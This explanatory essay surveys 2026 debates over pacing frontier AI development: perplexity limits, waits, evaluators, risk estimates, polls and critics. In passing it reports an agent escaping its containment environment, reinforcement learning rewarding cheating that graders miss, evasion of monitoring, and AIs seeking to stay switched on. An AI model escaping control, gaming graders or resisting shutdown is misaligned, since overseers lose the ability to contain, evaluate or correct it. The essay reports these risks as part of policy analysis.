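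Their reason goes beyond alignment. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Even if an aligned machine would do what people wanted, people who could not follow its reasoning could not tell if it had gone wrong, and they would have to trust it on every decision that mattered.

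Amodei's waits would slow progress without setting an end point, while a limit on the gap could hold AI at one level for as long as the safeguards fell short. Altman and Brockman say the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. The company reports that in September it suspended training and testing of its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost", because an agent had escaped from the environment meant to contain it. But Constantin points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to one that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is a fair description of the proposal so far. A limit that changes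 can still restrain people, unless they can change it themselves whenever they reach it.

### Could perplexity measure the gap?

OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The model processes a long text piece by piece, each time assigning a probability p to the piece that comes next. The logarithm of its perplexity, also called its loss, is the average of −ln p. A model that always gave the right piece a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

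Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of a modern system's ability comes from this kind of prediction, and that other techniques mainly make use of it. He published the company's own scores even though they help competitors. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68–0.70 and thinks major advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

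Unlike MIRI's limits on computing power, a limit on loss would not weaken as algorithms improve. Loss measures what training has achieved, so a more efficient algorithm would bring a company to the limit sooner instead of helping it avoid the limit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who prefers perplexity to computing power for this reason but is not sure it is the right measure for pacing.

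However, no perplexity score obviously corresponds to human-level ability. Language models are already far better than people at guessing the next word, yet people remain better at many other things. Companies would have to find out by experiment which abilities appear at which perplexity. Altman and Brockman suggest basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do, which cannot be determined from perplexity alone.

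On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer replied with the company's own loss curve and a list of problems. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it for a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarizes them:

- Loss does not register what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards it for good results.
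- A company can change its score by altering what it trains on or how it formats the test.
- A limit on loss would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

The capability index in the table combines results from many tests, and a higher score means greater capability.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
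| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A regulator who looked only at loss would have missed several gains on the index. OpenAI's o1 has the same loss as GPT-4o but scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four but comes third on the index. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140.

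The danger in the third point is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for achieving a result, so it can also reward cheating that the grader fails to notice. Kaplan wants companies to use several measures together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. This would be harder to game, but companies would have more to argue about when one measure crossed a limit and another did not. For now, even the loss figures are hard to compare because each company calculates them with its own code.

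### Is slowing down enough?

Häggström compares the AI companies to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. After the September essay, he complained that Amodei wanted to slow down to 50 when he needed to stop the car. After reading about the 14-day wait, he decided 85 would have been fairer.

Slowing down helps if tests would reveal a dangerous model before it was too late to stop, and Amodei and Häggström disagree largely about whether they would. Amodei thinks researchers can foresee some of the danger, because they can test each model before they build the next. Häggström thinks they can foresee almost none of it, in which case slowing down would only delay the disaster.

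Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related complaint in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He accepts that careful engineering deals with most of the problems of today's systems, and he strongly agrees with Amodei about liability and about leaving states free to act. But he thinks Amodei merely asserts that the same care will be enough for superintelligence. Anthropic's race to the top pushes its rivals toward Anthropic's standards, which Mowshowitz considers "woefully inadequate". If he is right, every company could meet those standards and the result could still be a disaster.

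The delay in pretraining may also slow Anthropic less than it appears to. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company had simply finished a round of pretraining and would now move on to later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. The question is a good one because, in Kaplan's own examples, the Sonnet models improved with hardly any change in loss. Another commenter replies that faking a delay after such a public announcement would be so brazen that an employee would probably expose it. That is a reason to believe the delay is real, but not that it sets capabilities back by six weeks.

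Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. He gives the same reason for adopting only 14 days voluntarily and leaving the longer wait to the law. Häggström finds that indefensible. He believes a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever its competitors do, and he supports a proposal called SURA, "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness".

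A third commenter defends Amodei by arguing that stopping is the worse choice if, for illustration, a fast race has an 80% chance of going well with Anthropic in it and only a 60% chance without it. That conclusion holds if stopping changes nothing else, but the second half of SURA is meant to change something else. Suppose Anthropic's withdrawal could prompt governments to agree on a joint slowdown that had a 90% chance of going well. Stopping would then be the better choice on the commenter's figures if the chance of such a response was above two-thirds. If Anthropic's presence improved the odds by only five percentage points instead of 20, a chance above about 17% would be enough. The case against stopping unilaterally therefore depends on how much safer Anthropic makes the race, which the company is badly placed to judge impartially.

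### Who should set the pace?

Some critics object more to Amodei's role in choosing the speed than to the speed he proposes. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere in his concern but puts his commercial ambitions first. At the time, Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public. It already did much of the testing that Amodei wanted the government to require of everyone, so the rules would cost its rivals more.

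A rule that favours one company can still be a good rule. A factory that has already installed filters gains when the law makes its competitors install them too, but the public also gets cleaner air. The benefit to Anthropic is a reason to check what the proposals leave out. On liability, at least, Amodei's proposal could cost his own company a great deal.

Karpf's criticism of embedded evaluators is harder to answer. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose large fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earned a fifth as much for similar work would soon apply to join the company, and if the company's own funders paid them equally well, they would not be independent. He expects something like the relationship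 between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal, and the accountants who had approved its books.

Amodei's second essay partly answers this objection by proposing mandatory testing by government-licensed testers, but it does not settle who would pay them. In its study of Anthropic, METR reached its own conclusions and had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted its report, which a captured auditor usually could not do. But Anthropic still decided how much of the evidence the public could read. Testing would be more independent if an agency collected fees from the companies, hired the evaluators itself, and could publish what they found.

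Goertzel is suspicious of all the executives who suddenly wanted to slow down. He finds much of what they say reasonable, and takes them more seriously than earlier prophets of doom because they build real AI systems. But he thinks their worry is "thoroughly tangled up with crass self-interest" and with a kind of elitism. He explains this mix of motives by arguing that evolution made people both selfish and cooperative, that life in large societies put the two further out of balance, and that people invent flattering stories to hide the conflict from themselves. In his view, Amodei could be entirely sincere and still have persuaded himself that what is good for Anthropic is good for the world.

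The elitism is the belief that safety depends on getting AI into the right hands. Goertzel replies that every person, company and country has both helpful and harmful tendencies, so no group is good enough for the rest to safely hand it the technology. This is a strong argument against letting a few companies set the limits, but a weaker one against slowing down, because if nobody is reliably good, the makers of a very powerful technology need more supervision. The theory also applies to everyone, including Goertzel, as he admits, so it cannot by itself show that Amodei is wrong.

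Investors' behaviour is slightly more informative than anyone's account of his motives. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, so shareholders evidently did not regard it as a crippling sacrifice. But the price may have risen for other reasons, and investors might react differently to a 90-day wait after every model.

Outsiders could judge the slowdown better if they could measure it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. If a company were really slowing down, it might shift computing power from capabilities to safety, and AI's share of capabilities research might stop growing. Anthropic chose these measures and produced the first figures itself, but it plans to let evaluators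 from several outside organizations monitor them.

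## What the eight cases share, where they differ, and how each sets priorities

Amodei and those who find his slowdown inadequate agree that AI is advancing too fast, but disagree mainly about whether tests would reveal a dangerous model in time. Many of the older disputes are similar. Everyone from Yudkowsky in 2000 to Amodei in 2026 took seriously the prospect of machines far more capable than people, and most wanted such machines to exist eventually. They reached opposite conclusions because they disagreed about a few premises, sometimes only one.

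People often compare these positions by the probability of disaster each person gives, nicknamed "p(doom)". Scher and colleagues report that Amodei puts the chance of a civilization-wide catastrophe at 10–25%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yudkowsky at above 95%, Bengio at 20% and Hinton at 10–20%. These lists are rough, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) has Hinton at about 50%. By disaster, some people mean extinction and others mean any permanent loss of control, and many don't say by when they expect it.

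| Position | Chance of disaster | Whose interests count | Can people stop it? | Does time buy safety? | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2000 | Lower from superintelligence than from nanotechnology | Everyone's, with daily deaths weighing heavily | No | No, it gives a superweapon time to arrive | Build a seed AI by 2010 or sooner |
| Joy, 2000 | Serious | Humanity's | Yes, if people agree to | Little, since defences would come too late | Give up the most dangerous research |
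| Goertzel, 2011 | Serious, but not "highly likely" | Humanity's | People cannot, but a machine could delay it | Yes, for up to 200 years or more | Build an AI nanny |
| Sutton and Faggella | Replacement is not in itself a disaster | All minds, including machines | No (Sutton) | Yes, if people use it to learn which machines are worthy (Faggella) | Study consciousness and worthiness, or build machines that learn |
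| Bostrom, 2003 | Any risk that people can reduce | Everyone who might ever live | Not considered | Yes, even over millions of years | Reduce existential risk |
| Bostrom, 2026 | Left open | People alive today | Perhaps, but a pause could backfire | Yes, usually for years rather than decades | Develop quickly, then pause before full deployment |
| Founders of OpenAI and Anthropic | Substantial | Humanity's | No | Yes, with frontier models to study | Build at the frontier and influence rivals |
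| Effective accelerationists | Low, or worth taking | Future intelligence of any kind, or people | They fear that governments could | No | Open models, more energy, few rules |
| Buterin | Serious for superintelligence | People's, especially those without power | For a year or two | Yes, if people build defences | Defensive technology |
| Supporters of a ban | From about 20% to near certainty | Living and future people's | Yes, if governments act together | Yes, perhaps over decades | An international prohibition |
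| Amodei, 2026 | 10–25% | Humanity's | They can slow it, but not halt it | Yes, an extra year or two would help greatly | Tests, waits and thresholds |

The priorities follow most closely from how much safety each writer expects more time to bring. Those who expect none want to hurry, while those who expect a great deal want to wait. Joy is the exception. He expected defences to fail however long people worked on them, so he wanted to abandon the research altogether.

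### Three disagreements that turn on one or two premises

Bostrom used much the same reasoning in 2003 and 2026, weighing what people lose by waiting against what they gain in safety, and changed only whose losses he counted. On the same assumptions about safety research, the best wait can be under ten years when counting only people alive today and well over a century when counting humanity's whole future. Choosing between these figures is an ethical question that no discovery about AI would settle.

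Yudkowsky changed his mind twice in moving from pursuing the singularity to trying to prevent it. He first gave up the belief that a superintelligence would automatically do what was right. That led him to stop trying to hasten the singularity, but for two decades he still hoped people would build a superintelligence with good aims. He began to campaign for a halt only when he came to think that people might agree to one. His first change of mind therefore does not by itself explain why he now wants to prevent the singularity.

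Amodei and the ban's supporters agree on more than their policies suggest. Bengio's 20% estimate falls within Amodei's range, and both want governments to intervene, yet Bengio signed the call for a prohibition while Amodei continues to build models. Amodei believes researchers can learn enough from each model to make the next one safe. If so, a halt would deprive them of the models they learn most from. MIRI expects methods that work on weaker systems to fail on the first one able to overpower people, in which case building more models would increase the danger without teaching researchers how to remove it.

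They also disagree about whether a halt is possible. A treaty between the United States and China that each could verify would answer Amodei's objection that a halt is infeasible. He could still object that it was undesirable, because he thinks people can build powerful AI safely. He has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, so this premise matters more to him than whether a halt is politically feasible.

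### How fast researchers and the public want AI to develop

AI researchers disagreed about how fast AI should progress when Katja Grace's team surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023. The Decoder reports that about 35% thought slower progress would be better, a similar share wanted faster progress, and 27% preferred the current pace. About three times as many wanted "much faster" progress (15.6%) as wanted much slower progress. The survey took place before most of the advances that alarmed Amodei.

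In a smaller survey, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 experts when people should build AGI, defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The possible answers were never; "eventually, but not soon"; soon, but not as fast as possible; and as fast as possible. Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided. Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed took part, and only about ten respondents were safety researchers, so the survey is better evidence of which opinions people tend to hold together than of how common those opinions are.

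Americans are much less divided. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), YouGov (2026) and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) asked similar questions at different times of the year and got nearly the same answer. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) and a Fox News survey described in Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) asked people to choose between caution and speed.

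| Poll | Who and when | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | Americans, published May 2025 | Develop AI slowly and get it right, even if that delays breakthroughs; or quickly, even with mistakes | 77% slowly, 23% quickly |
| Balara | Registered voters, published December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks; or rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
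| Pew Research Center | 5,119 adults, 17–23 February 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 63% too quickly, 19% right pace, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| YouGov | Americans, 29 May–1 June 2026 | The same | 65% too quickly, 22% right pace, 1% too slowly |
| Labow | 2,140 adults, 24–28 September 2026 | The same | 64% too quickly, about 25% right pace, 8% too slowly |

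Support for caution was higher in the 2025 polls partly because they offered no middle answer. Axios also mentioned mistakes in its wording of the fast option, which made that option less appealing. The Fox result is stronger evidence, because Fox gave voters the usual reason for speed, competition with China, and only a fifth accepted it.

People can think AI is developing too fast without wanting to stop it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not end it. Researchers try to measure the two attitudes separately. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), for example, used one scale for slowing AI and another for banning it. But the second scale averages answers about AI smarter than humans with answers about sentient robots, so someone who objected only to sentient robots would seem to half-support a ban on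 superintelligence.

People who want a slowdown may not agree on who should run it. In the September poll, 39% trusted neither the Democrats nor the Republicans to handle AI well. The shares who trusted one party more than the other were each smaller.

### Does a higher estimate of disaster predict support for stopping?

Among Field's experts, those who took the risk more seriously tended to want AGI later. On a five-point scale of agreement with the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 and those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. Field measured attitudes to risk but did not ask for a probability.

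Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. 63% of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. People who knew such terms were generally more worried, but worried people are also more likely to read about AI safety, so their worry could have come first. Field also gave each expert one of four short readings at random, including an excerpt from Joy's essay. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but the change was small enough that it could have been chance.

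The link between risk estimates and policy positions is much weaker among prominent people in the middle of the range. *The Economics of p(doom)* observes that Altman, Amodei and Musk had estimated the risk at about 10–25% and kept building AI, while Bengio, who put it at 20%, supports a prohibition. Positions are more predictable at the extremes. Yudkowsky wants a ban, and Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50% and wants a pause now. Irving (2026) says in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* that he does not claim precision and that people must act before the experts agree.

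An older survey even found that some of the people keenest to build general AI were the most worried about it. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked 170 experts in 2012 and 2013 to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs, and to predict the long-run effect on humanity. On average, the experts gave an 18% chance of an existential catastrophe. Participants from conferences on building general AI gave 24%, while the 29 who replied from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers gave 8%. The conference participants also gave a higher chance of an extremely good outcome than the most cited researchers did (28% against 20%), which may explain why people who fear the technology still work on it.

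The average expert estimate does not seem to have risen much over the following decade. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 2023 survey asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean was 16.2%, but the median was 5%, because a minority with high estimates raised the average. The questions differ too much for a close comparison. Estimates also depend heavily on who answers. An audience that had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave a median of about 50%.

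Researchers who agree about the danger can still disagree about what to do. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but they disagreed about timing and about how to govern it. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies.

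The estimate predicts so little because the value of a halt depends on how much danger it would remove. That is roughly

chance of disaster × chance that the halt holds × share of the risk removed if it does.

Someone who sees a greater risk can still expect less benefit from a halt, as an example with invented numbers shows. One person puts the risk at 20%, gives a halt a 50% chance of holding, and thinks a successful halt would remove three-quarters of the risk. This person expects a halt to reduce the risk by 7.5 percentage points. A second person puts the risk at 95%, but gives a halt only a 5% chance of holding and thinks a successful one would remove half the risk. This person expects a reduction of about 2.4 points. Yudkowsky's position in 2022 was much like the second person's.

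### Other ways of sorting the positions

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, classify experts by what they predict:

- The dominance doctrine holds that whoever first builds superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over everyone else.
- The extinction doctrine holds that people will lose control of it and die out or lose power permanently.
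- The replacement doctrine holds that AI will take over much human work without ending the present economic and political order.

The last of these concerns machines that replace workers. Despite its name, it is unrelated to the successor view, and most of its adherents do not expect a singularity.

The dominance doctrine gives governments their main motive to race. In this view, once AI does most AI research, the leader improves faster than anyone else and its lead can only grow. It then develops weapons and defences that make even a nuclear rival helpless, and can disarm everyone with little loss to itself. The first step assumes that rivals cannot steal or copy the leader's methods, and the last assumes that the leader still controls its own AI. The dominance and extinction doctrines differ mainly on this last assumption. Two governments could therefore agree about how powerful superintelligence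 would be, yet one could race for it while the other tried to ban it.

Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hedge. They cite Amodei several times for the dominance doctrine, though his 10–25% estimate also places him partly in the extinction doctrine. One of the four, Andrea Miotti, leads a campaign for a ban, but readers can use the classification without supporting one.

Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy's 2015 survey, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, sorts proposals by where they act. Some act on society, through regulation or relinquishment, some restrain a machine from outside, for example by confining it, and some try to make it safe through its internal design. This shows that many remedies are compatible. MIRI's treaty, for example, acts on society to give people time to work on design.

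These schemes, like Danaher's earlier one, do not classify people by whose interests they count. Each could therefore put Bostrom's two calculations in the same category, even though one recommends waiting far longer than the other.

### Problems that would remain if alignment worked

Almost every priority in the first table concerns alignment or timing. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that focusing on these two issues leaves out much of what will decide how the future goes. They reject the common view that people will either fail at alignment and lose everything, or succeed and let superintelligence solve the remaining problems.

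They expect progress to speed up so much that a century of discoveries could fit into a decade. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking done by AI grows more than 500 times faster, and they expect the speedup to come when AI's total begins to rival that of people. Mathematics and computing would speed up most, and fields that need slow experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less.

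People would not make decisions faster just because events moved faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

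The resulting "grand challenges" include new weapons, the seizure of power by whoever controls superintelligence, the rights of digital minds, claims to resources in space, and AI that distorts public debate. An aligned superintelligence could help with many of these, but some will arrive before it does, and the chance to address others will pass early. For example, rival groups can agree to share power while none of them knows who will win, but the winner will have much less reason to agree afterwards.

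MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want governments to start on several things now:

- spread data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, so that no single group controls them;
- build AI tools that help people negotiate and make decisions;
- remove rules that needlessly stop officials from using advanced AI;
- begin to design laws for digital minds and for property in space.

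How much this agenda matters depends on the chance of disaster, because laws about space are useless if a misaligned machine kills everyone first. Someone who puts that chance at 95% expects such laws to matter in 5% of futures. Someone who puts it at 15% expects them to matter in 85%, so the same work is 17 times as valuable by the second estimate. This gives Yudkowsky a good reason to leave the work to others, but the AI companies have less of an excuse, since their plans assume that alignment will probably work. A long halt would also help the agenda, provided governments used the extra time to work on it.

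### Critics of the shared frame

Some critics reject the assumption behind all these positions, that the singularity is coming. The science writer John Horgan argued in 2008 that the singularity was a religious vision rather than a scientific one, and that it distracted people from real problems. Like many religious believers, those who expect it await an event that will transform the world, and some hope it will save them from death. But a forecast can resemble a prophecy and still be right, and Vinge's includes dates, so events could prove it wrong. Horgan also argued that scientists were nowhere near understanding the brain well enough to copy it. Engineers nonetheless built today's AI without that understanding, by training neural networks.

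The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make a more political criticism in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), which groups together transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, and traces them to 20th-century eugenics. They argue that people who promise utopia and people who warn of extinction both use an imagined future to justify building AI, and draw attention away from present harms such as biased algorithms and environmental damage.

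These circles do overlap, as the origin of the word "singularitarian" and the funding of AI safety research show. Defenders reply that the seven movements hold incompatible beliefs and that many effective altruists mainly want to help the poor. The origin of an idea also does not determine whether it is true, and the campaign for a ban is hard to describe as an excuse for building AI. The criticism is more serious for Bostrom's 2003 argument. If 10³⁸ lives per century are at stake, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving them outweighs any harm to people alive today. But the case for caution does not need such numbers, because the deaths of the eight billion people alive today would be reason enough.

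O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, sees talk of inevitable superintelligence as a claim to power. He argues that the builders make themselves humanity's "reluctant guardians" by warning of a catastrophe that only they can avert, and that this role requires huge investment and little regulation. Meanwhile, he says, governments draft rules for hypothetical systems and neglect warehouse workers whose movements algorithms control. His example is Biden's order on AI, which mentioned labour and civil rights but placed its strongest duties on the developers of very large models.

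This charge fits the inevitability argument well. A company gains if everyone believes that refusing to build is pointless, and the belief can be self-fulfilling, because people seldom try to stop what they think they cannot stop. The charge fits campaigners for a ban poorly, since they deny that superintelligence is inevitable and want to shut down the companies' most profitable line of research. O'Sullivan also says that the fear has very little to do with any scientific consensus. In Field's survey, 43% of the experts thought people generally overstate catastrophic risks, which partly supports him. But 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about those risks, so the fear is not confined to executives. A government can also protect warehouse workers while inspecting frontier models.

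In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economist Noah Smith (2026) sets out both sides before asking whether the debate concentrates too much on recursive self-improvement. Ramez Naam argues that AI can still automate only short pieces of AI research, and that each improvement will speed up research less than the last. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress takes more resources than before. On the other side, METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Dwarkesh Patel points out that AI could not add reliably in 2023 but has since solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics because in both, researchers can check the answers and let AIs practise thousands of times.

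The dispute is about whether AI speeds up research faster than the amount of research needed for each new generation grows. Suppose each generation of AI makes research twice as fast. If each new generation takes one and a half times as much research as the last, it arrives in three-quarters of the time, and progress accelerates toward an explosion. If it takes three times as much research, it takes 50% longer to arrive, and progress slows down.

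Some of the proposals depend heavily on whether an intelligence explosion happens. Amodei's 60-to-90-day waits are meant to stop each model from quickly building the next, so they would achieve much less if models could not do that. Other proposals hardly depend on it, since Joy's warning about engineered diseases and Buterin's case for vaccines and clean air hold without an explosion. MIRI's case depends on a machine being able to defeat humanity. Such a machine would be as dangerous after thirty years of steady progress as after one year of explosive progress, unless people had used the extra time to learn how to control it.
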